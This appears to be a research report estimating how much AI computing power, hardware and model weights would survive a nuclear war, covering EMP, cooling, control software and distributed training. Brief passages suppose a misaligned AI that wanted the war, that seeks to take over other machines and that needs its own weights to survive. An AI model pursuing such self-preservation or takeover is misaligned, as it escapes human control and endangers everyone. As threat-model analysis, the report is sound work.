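Home computers do better in every case, and strikes on data centers would hardly affect them. After the largest war, home computers with at least 16 GB of memory available for a model would have between 0.8 and 13 million H100e worldwide, similar to the 2 to 14 million that deliberate strikes would leave in the data centers of the nuclear-armed states and their allies. However, the home computers would be spread across tens of millions of places, and linking them into one system would be very difficult.

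### Servers without AI chips

Most of the world's servers have only ordinary processors, which are slow at arithmetic. Manufacturers ship somewhat more than 12 million a year, so if servers last five or six years, about 70 million are in use. At an average of 10 TFLOPS each, they total about 0.7 million H100e. The range is 0.3 to 3 million because the newest processors are many times faster than old ones.

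These servers have far more memory than gaming cards, often hundreds of gigabytes. That suits "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 31 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time. At 4 bits per weight, the processor reads only 1.5 GB per token. A server that reads 200 GB per second could in theory produce about 130 tokens per second, and an office desktop perhaps 50. The model's July 2025 version scored 71 percent on GPQA Diamond, three points below EXAONE 4.0.

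A server with more than 500 GB could hold an open-weight model with a trillion weights. If the model used 32 billion of them for each token, it could generate at most about 12 tokens per second, fast enough for a conversation. Reading a long document would be much slower, because that depends on arithmetic speed. A text of 100,000 tokens would take at least 11 minutes at 10 TFLOPS, compared with about 6 seconds on an H100. Processor-only servers could answer questions or write short programs, but they would be poor at long tasks that involve a lot of reading, and nearly useless for training.

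Perhaps a third of these servers are outside large commercial data centers, in places such as offices, universities, hospitals and telephone exchanges. Universities are often in smaller cities with few military targets. Telephone exchanges are in almost every town and usually have backup batteries, often with a generator. The main exchanges in large cities could be attacked, however, because American plans include key communications as targets. Office servers are mostly in business districts and would fare worst in an attack on cities.

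### Chips that are not yet running

The figure of 40 million H100e for AI data centers leaves out chips that customers have received but not yet switched on. At the end of 2025, these chips totaled about 4 million H100e, or about one quarter's sales. At the recent growth rate, quarterly sales should now be 8 to 10 million H100e, or roughly 0.7 million a week.

If installation takes 13 weeks, about 9 million H100e have arrived but are not yet running. The delay could be from 6 to 16 weeks, which gives a range of 4 to 11 million. Another two to six weeks of production, or 1.4 to 4.2 million H100e, is probably in server factories, in warehouses or in transit to customers. Together, the two groups total about 12 million H100e, with a range of 6 to 15 million.

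Few of these chips are likely to be at sea, because AI servers are so valuable that makers usually send them by air, which takes days. Ships and ports mostly handle heavier equipment such as transformers and cooling units. Most of the waiting chips are probably in unfinished halls at the data centers that will use them, and would survive or burn with the rest of the site. Those still in the supply chain are mainly in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. A war with China would endanger the stock in Taiwan, while the stock in Mexico might survive any of the three wars.

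Undamaged chips would be hard to use. Many of the newest come in liquid-cooled racks that need special pipes, pumps and power supplies, and a chip without its server board is useless. Complete air-cooled servers would be the most valuable, since they can run in an ordinary server room and should last for years in dry storage.

Shops and distributors also have gaming cards in stock. At about a million sales a week, four to ten weeks of inventory would be 4 to 10 million cards. New cards are faster than the average card in use, so these would add 0.5 to 1.2 million H100e. The true figure may be near the low end, because Peddie thinks customers have been rushing to buy before prices rise further.

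| Before any war losses | H100e before the memory filter (millions) | H100e with at least 16 GB (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices in use | 13–60 | 2–17 |
| Gaming cards in stock | 0.5–1.2 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Processor-only servers | 0.3–3 | 0.3–3 |
| AI chips not yet running | 6–15 | 6–15 |
| Total | 20–80 | 8–36 |

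## Why a machine outside the target zones might still be unusable

A computer outside the target zones may still be unusable. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) could damage it, which would lower the "share undamaged" in the formula. A lack of electricity, cooling, control software or model weights would lower the "share usable". The range for each loss is a judgment and assumes that staff can reach the building and know how to run it.

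### A fast pulse and a slow one

A warhead that explodes 75 to 300 km up sends an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) to every place within its line of sight, but does no blast damage on the ground. The pulse from an explosion at 200 km covers about 3 million square miles, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. That is close to the area of the contiguous United States, though the pulse is much weaker in some places than in others. Just two or three such explosions might disrupt military communications across a continent. Such explosions are plausible in any of the three wars, but not certain.

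The fast part of the pulse starts with gamma rays, which hit air molecules high in the atmosphere and knock electrons loose. Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them radiate a pulse that rises within a few billionths of a second. Where the pulse is strongest, it reaches about 50,000 volts per meter. The freed electrons also make the air conductive, which short-circuits the pulse and limits its peak. A small weapon can therefore produce a stronger pulse than a much larger one, according to a 2010 report on the power grid by the engineering company Metatech. Cables act as antennas and carry the surge into whatever they connect.

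The slow part of the pulse lasts from a second to several minutes, as the explosion disturbs Earth's magnetic field. It can disrupt a data center's electricity supply but hardly affects its computers. Its electric field is only tens of volts per kilometer, so a one-meter cable would pick up a few hundredths of a volt. At 35 volts per kilometer, a 200 km power line would pick up 7,000 volts. That voltage drives a nearly steady current through transformers designed for alternating current. Their iron cores saturate, their windings heat up, and the voltage of a whole region's grid can collapse.

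### Where the tests disagree

The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) describes tests in which engineers put working industrial control systems in an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) simulator and raised the field strength in eight steps. Every system failed in some way. Some gave false readings, some needed a restart and others needed new parts. Often one port on a device failed while the port beside it kept working. Desktop computers were among the most vulnerable items.

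Metatech also sent pulses directly into individual ports, which shows more exactly what fails and at what voltage.

| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight-port network switch | Stopped at 2,000–2,500 volts; worked again after a power reset |
| Network port of a PC | Stopped at 4,500–5,000 volts; worked again after a reboot |
| Serial port of a PC | Died at 750 volts |
| Power plug of a PC | No problem in the tests |
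| Industrial controllers | Damage from 600 volts in one make and 3,300 in another |

Metatech estimates that surges of 1,000 to 10,000 volts would reach the internal cables of ordinary buildings. That range overlaps with most of the failure levels in the table, so only some of the equipment in an exposed building would fail. A restart would fix many of the failures. The older type of serial port that did worst is rare on modern computers.

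Sources disagree most about the grid. The EMP Commission considered it inevitable that the power system in the exposed region would collapse, and warned that damage to large components could keep parts of it down for a year or more. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund, reached a milder conclusion in 2019 after a three-year study. According to the summary in EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, the slow pulse could black out several states but is unlikely to cause widespread immediate damage to transformers. EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided utilities had protected their electronics against the fast pulse. In November 2020 it was testing such protection in 19 substations.

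The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, whose members come from the military, government, laboratories and industry, criticized the study's assumptions in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019). It objected that EPRI had modeled a single explosion at 200 km, when one at 75 km would produce nearly three times the peak field. EPRI also used a slow pulse of 35 volts per kilometer, while the EMP Commission recommended 85. EPRI predicted that the eastern United States would lose only about 40 percent as much load as the same grid lost in the 2003 blackout, which began when power lines touched overgrown trees. The task force found that hard to believe for an attack that would cause thousands of faults at once.

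The two sides also disagree about protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong. Tests for the EMP Commission found problems at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while EPRI's found them at 15,000 to 80,000. Bowman, Guttromson and colleagues tested relays at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Conducted Electromagnetic Pulse Testing of Digital Protective Relay Circuits* reports no damage or false operation below 180,000 volts, well above the surge they expected in a substation. The results may differ partly because the teams applied the pulse in different places. The Sandia team sent it into a long outdoor cable with other equipment attached, which would weaken it on the way, while Metatech applied it to single ports.

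EPRI's figures seem more convincing on the relays themselves, and the task force's objections seem strongest on the size and number of the explosions, since a nuclear war would probably involve more than one. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024), from a modeling project of several national laboratories, describes the vulnerability of the American grid as "not well known". The dispute matters for computers mainly because the amount of damage to the grid would affect how long the power was off.

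### AI servers are almost untested

There seems to be no public test of how a modern AI rack withstands an electromagnetic pulse. In 2020 EPRI still listed equipment that uses electricity, as opposed to equipment that delivers it, as a subject for future research. The nearest evidence is the EMP Commission's work on servers, routers and network switches of the 2000s, some of which restarted by themselves while others needed new network cards. Newer electronics are not necessarily tougher, since later generations of personal computers failed in weaker fields than earlier ones in laboratory tests around 2004. Many data center operators have ignored the risk and installed no protection, according to the Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*.

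Other results are more encouraging. Rooney, Bollen and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP*, exposed three types of relay to fields of 74,000 to 90,000 volts per meter, well above the usual worst case. The relays sat in open racks with no shielding, and the only effect was a frozen display on one unit. Simple surge protectors prevented most of the damage from pulses carried by the cables. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research*, similarly reports that devices withstood the field itself better than expected, but that surges in cables were larger than expected and caused damage at lower voltages.

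If surges enter mainly through cables, AI data centers have an advantage, because their long internal links are mostly glass fiber, which picks up no surge. Copper remains in the short links inside racks, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, the sensors and the power supply. The EMP Commission calculated that a 200-foot network cable would collect about seven times the surge of a 25-foot one. Buildings can also provide protection, and of the substation buildings EPRI tested, those with metal on all six sides provided the most.

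The commission also offered a crude rule that doubling the peak field multiplies the damage by about ten. If 2 percent of AI servers failed permanently at 25,000 volts per meter, the ordinary case in EPRI's study, about 20 percent would fail at 50,000. The 2 percent is a guess, but it is consistent with fiber and metal racks protecting most of the chips. So 80 to 98 percent of the AI servers in an exposed region would survive, and nearly all of them would if no warhead exploded at high altitude. Home computers have thinner walls around them and often longer copper cables, so the estimate for them is 60 to 95 percent.

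### Power for each H100e

How much electricity a region would have after a war is a separate question, but the need is easy to calculate:

Site power = H100e × computer power per H100e × cooling overhead

An H100 chip draws 700 watts at full load. Adding its share of the server's processors, memory and fans brings that to about 1,275 watts. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for switches and other equipment, which gives 1.45 kilowatts (kW). Cooling and electrical losses raise the total by a factor of about 1.2 at large cloud companies' sites and 1.4 elsewhere. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they need less power for each H100e. The other data center rows below start from the computing power per megawatt at known sites.

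| Hardware | kW per H100e, computers only | kW per H100e, with cooling | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 servers | 0.8 | 0.9–1.1 | 9–11 MW | 90–110 MW |
| Average of the five largest campuses | 0.9 | 1.1–1.3 | 11–13 MW | 110–130 MW |
| Nvidia H100 servers | 1.45 | 1.7–2.0 | 17–20 MW | 170–200 MW |
| Huawei servers at Horinger | 2.1 | 2.5–2.9 | 25–29 MW | 250–290 MW |
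| Gaming computers | 2.3–3.2 | 2.3–3.2 | 23–32 MW | 230–320 MW |

The gaming row assumes that three of the fastest cards, or eight RTX 5070s, equal one H100. It includes the whole computer, not just the card, but adds nothing for cooling because a room with a window is usually enough.

A reasonable estimate for a typical mix of recent machines is 1.2 kW per H100e, so 10,000 H100e would need about 12 megawatts and 100,000 would need about 120. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says a gigawatt is about what a million American homes draw. By that measure, one H100e draws slightly more power than one home.

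A power shortage would therefore reduce the usable stock in proportion, but the size of the loss would depend on the machines. Ten megawatts could run B300s equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, or only 5,000 actual H100s. Anyone short of electricity would want to switch on the newest servers first, but those are often the hardest to cool.

### Cooling can stop within minutes

The densest AI racks draw around 130 kW, too much heat for air to carry away from such a small space. Pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips, and the liquid gives up its heat to a second loop that runs to cooling units outside. If the outside loop stops, the liquid around the chips keeps circulating and warms up:

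Time to overheat = mass of liquid × heat capacity × allowed temperature rise ÷ heat produced

With a heat capacity of 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per °C and an allowed rise of 30°C, 200 kg of water per rack can absorb the rack's heat for a little over three minutes. If the pumps beside the rack stop as well, only the metal and the small amount of liquid touching each chip can absorb heat. A 1,000-watt chip warms half a kilogram of copper by about 5°C every second, so it would slow itself down and then shut off in well under a minute.

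These automatic shutdowns usually protect the hardware, so a cooling failure makes a rack unusable without destroying it. A site can have power for its servers but be unable to use it because the cooling pumps have stopped. Batteries typically keep servers running for some minutes while the diesel generators start, but if the pumps are not on the batteries too, the racks may overheat in that time.

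A hall full of older air-cooled servers also overheats, but more slowly, and in cold weather the staff could run some of the machines with outside air. Keeping servers cool would be harder in warm places. Fortune (2026) reports that high temperatures make cooling equipment fail faster, and cites an analysis in which almost 7,000 of 8,808 data centers were in places with typical temperatures outside the best range for servers. During the British heat wave of July 2022, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down equipment in London, even though grid power and staff were available.

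The fast pulse could also disable cooling, because many pumps, valves and chillers are run by small industrial controllers, the kind of device that failed at 600 to 3,300 volts in Metatech's tests. Sites that cool by evaporating water need a working water supply, and pipes without antifreeze could burst if circulation stopped in a hard winter. If electricity were available, perhaps 60 to 90 percent of the undamaged computing power in the warring countries could still be cooled, after some improvising. In neutral countries, where most sites would never have lost power suddenly, the share would more likely be 80 to 95 percent.

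### Undersea cables and exchange points

A data center can run a model for people in the same building without an outside network connection. It needs one to serve anyone farther away, and a much faster one to work with other sites on a single computation.

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. Their fiber is immune to EMP, but long cables also contain a copper conductor that carries power from shore stations to amplifiers on the seabed. CISA (2019), the American agency for protecting infrastructure, recommends planning for a slow pulse of 85 volts per kilometer for both undersea cables and the grid. An attacker could also destroy the shore stations, some of which are close to ports and naval bases. Repairs depend on a few dozen specialized ships. After a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the repair took about five weeks, even in peacetime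 and with other countries willing to help.

On land, networks pass traffic to one another at exchange points. The busiest are in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, so an attack on cities would destroy many of them. Much of Johor's international traffic passes through Singapore. Networks can often route traffic around a missing exchange, but the remaining routes would be slow and crowded. Even where the equipment was sound, links could fail days after the explosions as backup power ran out. In 2008 the EMP Commission found that telephone and network sites typically had enough for 4 to 72 hours.

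### Control software in another place

Large operators use software to assign work to their servers, control who may use them and choose which programs they load. That software often runs in a different building from the servers, and sometimes in a different country. When this software fails, undamaged machines can become unreachable or useless, as three outages show.

On October 4, 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut the links between Facebook's data centers. The company's domain name servers then became unreachable from the internet, and the tools its engineers normally used to fix such problems stopped working. Staff had to go to the data centers, where the security systems slowed them down. The repair took about six hours, although no server had been damaged.

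In October 2025 a software fault deleted the internet address of an Amazon database service in Northern Virginia. Amazon restored the address within about three hours. Virtual machines that were already running mostly kept working, but customers in the region had trouble starting new ones for much of the day because the system that starts them depended on the database. Some services in other parts of the world also failed because they relied on Northern Virginia for tasks such as managing accounts.

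Google's cloud outage on June 12, 2025, came from the software that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's limits. A policy with blank fields reached Google's data centers around the world within seconds and crashed that software in each one. For several hours, customers could not send new instructions to their cloud services, but existing virtual machines kept running.

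In both the Amazon and the Google failures, machines that were already on kept running. In a nuclear war, a blackout would turn most machines off, and restarting them from nothing would require the same services that failed in these outages. Servers might also fail to start because the site from which they normally download programs at startup had been destroyed. All three companies had electricity, working telephones and thousands of skilled engineers during their outages.

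Expiring licenses, expiring certificates and drifting clocks would cause problems more slowly. Nvidia's software for dividing a chip among several virtual machines has to renew its license from a server and reduces performance if it cannot. Servers often prove their identity with digital certificates, and public ones now last at most 200 days. Many data centers get the time from GPS satellites, which a war might disable. A server's own clock drifts by a few seconds a day, but common login systems allow a difference of five minutes, so the error would take months to matter. An administrator with the right passwords could solve most of these problems by issuing new certificates and choosing one clock as the standard.

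Operators would keep or regain control of some data centers much more easily than others. Some cloud systems, sold mainly to armed forces and intelligence agencies, run with no outside connection, and many supercomputer centers control their machines locally. Foreign-owned campuses in neutral countries might be the hardest to recover, because the staff on site might be unable to log in. Within the first few months, operators might regain control of 40 to 90 percent of the otherwise working computing power in the warring countries and 30 to 90 percent in neutral ones.

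### Which copies of the weights survive

A model's weights are stored as ordinary files, and even a trillion-weight model, at 500 gigabytes, fits on a single disk. Data centers that run a model keep a copy of the weights on local storage and load it into the chips' memory. A power cut erases the copy in memory but leaves the one on disk.

Developers of closed models keep copies of the models in the data centers where they train them, in those that serve customers, and in backup storage. These sites are limited in number and often large, so an attacker might target them. The files are usually encrypted, so a surviving copy is unusable if the keys were in another building that burned.

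Open-weight models have neither weakness, because companies, universities and hobbyists in many countries have downloaded them and the files need no key. If each of n copies has the same independent chance p of being destroyed, the chance of losing all of them is pⁿ. With an 80 percent chance of loss per copy, all of ten copies would be lost about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), and all of a thousand practically never. Real losses are not independent, since one attack can destroy many sites, but this reduces the chance of survival more for closed models than for open ones, whose copies are spread across countries and homes.

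Keeping files in one place is risky even in peacetime. A fire at a South Korean government data center in September 2025 destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. The files had no outside backup, reportedly because there was too much data to copy. A model is more than a thousand times smaller, so it would be easier to back up.

Most AI data centers that still worked would probably have a capable model on site, or could get one on a disk from the nearest university, so the loss from missing weights is at most about 10 percent. But of the 96 million home computers with enough memory for a useful model, probably only 2 to 10 million (roughly 2 to 10 percent) already hold one.

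### The combined loss

Each combined figure in the table is the product of the four shares and assumes that electricity and staff are available. The upper figures for EMP allow for a war without high-altitude explosions. Combined figures for data centers are rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

| Share left after each loss | AI data centers, warring countries | AI data centers, neutral countries | Home computers, warring countries |
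|---|---|---|---|
| EMP damage | 80–100% | 90–100% | 60–100% |
| Cooling and site equipment | 60–90% | 80–95% | 95–100% |
| Connections and control software | 40–90% | 30–90% | 80–95% |
| Weights | 90–100% | 90–100% | 2–10% |
| All four combined | 15–80% | 20–85% | 1–10% |

Most of the uncertainty about data centers comes from their control software, and nobody has tried to restart a large cloud after losing most of the sites that manage it. Equipment would also tend to fail at the same time, because an electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy servers would destroy cooling controllers and network switches too.

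For home computers, the main obstacle is missing model weights. It is also the easiest to remove, because owners could pass the files from house to house on ordinary disks. With the weights, 45 to 95 percent of home computers would be usable wherever there was power.

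## How much computing power a capable AI needs, and whether scattered machines can supply it

Running a large AI model takes one to three servers, while training one from scratch takes hundreds or thousands of closely linked chips. Scattered machines are therefore well suited to running models but poorly suited to training them, though newer training methods have reduced this disadvantage.

### Fitting a model into memory

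A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight. A typical AI server of 2023 or 2024 has eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in all, so the model fits in one server with 140 GB to spare. The server and its cooling draw about 14 to 16 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an open-weight model of this size. The model has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

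Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is almost three times as large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's public download page, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The model is the earlier Kimi K3 with more training added at the end, according to Kimi, the company's product site. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format, which comes to about 1,500 GB including the format's scaling factors. Three H100 servers could hold that, or one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, which have 288 GB each. Moonshot also tested Kimi K3 on other companies' chips, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so survivors might not need Nvidia's.

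Developers of closed models keep the models' sizes secret. Outsiders guess that the largest have around 10 trillion weights, which would take up 5,000 GB at 4 bits per weight. Three B300 servers, or about 60 H100e, could hold a model of that size.

### Words per second and parallel agents

Many AI agents can share one copy of a model, because each time the chips read the weights, they can use them for every agent at once. A model like Kimi K2 needs only some of its weights for each token, but different agents need different ones, so a busy server may have to read nearly all 500 GB each time. It must also read each agent's stored text. If that text takes 5 GB per agent, enough for roughly 100,000 tokens, and other software takes 40 GB, the server has room for 20 agents.

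An H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, so eight can read 26,800. If real software achieves half of that, the speed is:

Tokens per second for each agent = ½ × 26,800 ÷ (500 + 100) ≈ 22

Four tokens make about three English words, so the 20 agents together write about 330 words per second. Each could write 1.4 million words a day. The table applies the same method to Kimi K3.1 Pro and to larger numbers of machines.

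| Model and hardware | H100e per copy | Agents per copy | Agents on 1,000 H100e | Words per second on 1,000 H100e | Agents on 10,000 H100e | Words per second on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight model, H100s | 8 | 20 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 400,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, H100s | 24 | 70 | 2,900 | 50,000 | 29,000 | 500,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, B300s | 20 | 140 | 7,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 800,000 |

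The B300s support more than twice as many agents per H100e because they have more memory left over after loading the weights.

A large, well-run data center can do much better than the table suggests. According to figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, it served a model with 671 billion weights on about 1,800 chips similar to H100s on one day in February 2025. The chips produced 168 billion tokens that day, or roughly 800,000 words per second for every 1,000 chips. At DeepSeek's usual speed of about 21 tokens per second for each user, 1,000 chips could serve 50,000 conversations at once.

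DeepSeek's advantage had two main causes. It spread each copy of the model over many linked servers, so each chip read only a few of the weights and used them to serve many users at once. The conversations were also short, with an average of about 5,000 tokens in memory. Agents on long tasks need far more memory, and a lone surviving server cannot share its work with a hundred others. The table is therefore a better guide to what scattered machines could do, while DeepSeek's figures are a better guide to a large site that survived intact.

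### How far open models trail closed ones

Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best models that companies sell. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. It has about 1.1 trillion weights, so a 4-bit version would just fit in one H100 server.

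Results vary from test to test. Kimi's developer reports scores of 65.7 percent for Kimi, 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks. The developer chose which results to publish, but an outside index gave a similar ranking in October, with 55 points for Kimi, 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Astra (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

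Other comparisons find a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This is perhaps because developers tune open models more heavily for public tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, which could matter to an AI trying to take over other machines. The best open-weight model is therefore probably 3 to 10 months behind the best public models, and further behind any that companies have not released.

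A lag of this size would make little difference to what survivors could do with a model. In 2026 it is about one model generation. Epoch AI compares the average gap on its index to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Which model's weights survive could matter more to an AI that had wanted the war. Such an AI would probably be a closed model, and a surviving copy of Kimi, an open model, would not share its goals unless someone trained it to. The AI would need its own weights to survive somewhere a person or another copy of it could load them.

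### Training from scratch

A common rule estimates the arithmetic in a training run from the number of weights the model uses for each token and the amount of text:

Operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴, operations. Large runs typically achieve around 40 percent of a chip's peak speed. At that rate, an H100 using 16-bit numbers performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year, so Kimi K2's training equals about 240 H100-years.

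| Training run | Operations | H100-years | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 240 | 3 months | 9 days | 1 day |
| Kimi K3, if it used 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1,500 | 18 months | 8 weeks | 5 days |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | 24,000 | 24 years | 2.4 years | 3 months |

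The second row uses Yicai's figure of 104 billion weights per token, but its number of training tokens is a guess, about twice Kimi K2's. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of its 2024 model, could nearly halve all the times in the table.

The row for 10²⁶ is the most useful for judging whether survivors could match the leading companies, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that set new records. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models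 to have used more. Nesov's calculations assume 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5, which is why the table includes its last row.

Even 10²⁶ operations is a small job for a leading company. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all of those machines had worked on one run at 40 percent of peak speed, they would have finished in under two days. Companies use most of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, many of which fail. Survivors could skip much of the experimenting if they followed a published recipe, but not if they wanted a model better than any built before the war.

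### Improving a model without starting over

Survivors could start with already trained weights instead of random ones. Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

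Post-training alone can make a model much more capable. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital. Moonshot likewise made Kimi K3.1 Pro better than Kimi K3 mainly by adding post-training.

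The amount of computing used for post-training varies widely. DeepSeek turned its V3 model into R1, a much better reasoner, with about 147,000 chip-hours (17 chip-years) of reinforcement learning. Moonshot has said only that K3.1 Pro's post-training was substantially larger than K3's, and it may have taken a hundred times as much computing as R1's. Either would take less computing than a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

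Training also requires a minimum amount of memory. Ordinary training uses about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores corrections and running averages along with the weights. A trillion-weight model therefore needs 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s, and Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 560 H100s. Methods that freeze the original weights and train a small add-on need much less memory, but they may not be enough to teach a model difficult new abilities.

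### How fast the requirement falls

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls as researchers find better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Similarly, Moonshot says it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier.

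If the requirement fell threefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could then complete them in under 11 months, instead of the eight years it would need today.

A nuclear war would probably slow this progress. Many of the researchers live near San Francisco, London, Beijing and a few other large cities, and testing new ideas takes chips, which would be scarce. AI agents could do some of the research if they survived with enough computing power, but the shortage of chips would limit them too.

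It is also uncertain whether the gains apply to small clusters, because some methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from such methods, and that small models had improved far more slowly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one method saves 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Davidson expects the effect to slow large AI companies only slightly, partly because of the way they probably measure their progress.

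A small group of survivors with 1,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, enough for most of today's methods to be useful. A group with only 50 could not reach that scale in a year, and might learn little from its small experiments about what would work in a larger run.

### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of text. After every step, which may take ten seconds, each group calculates how its copy should change. All the groups then average these changes before any of them can begin the next step.

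A model with 100 billion weights produces 200 GB of changes per step if each takes two bytes. Inside an AI data center, a server with eight network links of 400 gigabits per second can send that in about half a second. A home or small office might have a link of 100 megabits per second:

200 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 megabits per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

A long training run can have 100,000 steps. At 4.4 hours each, the exchanges alone would take 50 years.

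Google DeepMind researchers developed DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which lets sites exchange changes much less often (Douillard et al., 2023). Every site starts with the same weights, trains alone for perhaps 500 steps, and then sends only the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The sites average these differences, apply the result to the shared model and start again. In tests with eight sites and fairly small models, DiLoCo did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. It also coped when sites dropped out or joined partway through, which would be common after a war.

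In the example, 500 steps of ten seconds take 1.4 hours and the exchange still takes 4.4, so the chips would be idle three-quarters of the time. Storing each change in 4 bits cuts the exchange to 1.1 hours. A later version of DiLoCo sends the changes in pieces while training continues, which could avoid most of the remaining delay. At 1 gigabit per second, a common office speed, the exchange would take under seven minutes. Slow links are therefore manageable for DiLoCo, provided they survive.

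Memory is a harder limit, because each site has to hold the whole model. A hundred sites with 100 H100s each would have 10,000 in total, enough in theory for a run of 10²⁶ operations in ten months. But no site would have the 200 H100s needed to hold a trillion-weight model during training, so together they could train only smaller models. A gaming computer with 24 GB of memory could train a model of about 1.5 billion weights, which is far too small to be a capable general model.

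Splitting one model between sites would get around this, but the sites would have to exchange intermediate results many times during every step. *Protocol Models*, a 2025 paper from the company Pluralis, describes a way to compress those results about a hundredfold and reports training models with billions of weights over links as slow as 80 megabits per second. Nobody seems to have shown that the method works for models a hundred times larger.

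### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models on machines in different countries. In November 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. It used a version of DiLoCo and up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips spent 83 to 96 percent of their time computing, so the long distances between them wasted little time.

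Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training.

| Run | How the machines were linked | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
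| Kimi K2 (2025) | Data center network | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |

Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That put it years behind the best models of its day, mainly because it was trained with so little computing power. The training method seems sound, since Llama 2 70B used more computation in an ordinary data center to reach similar scores. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier, and a run 200 times larger would reach 10²⁶ operations.

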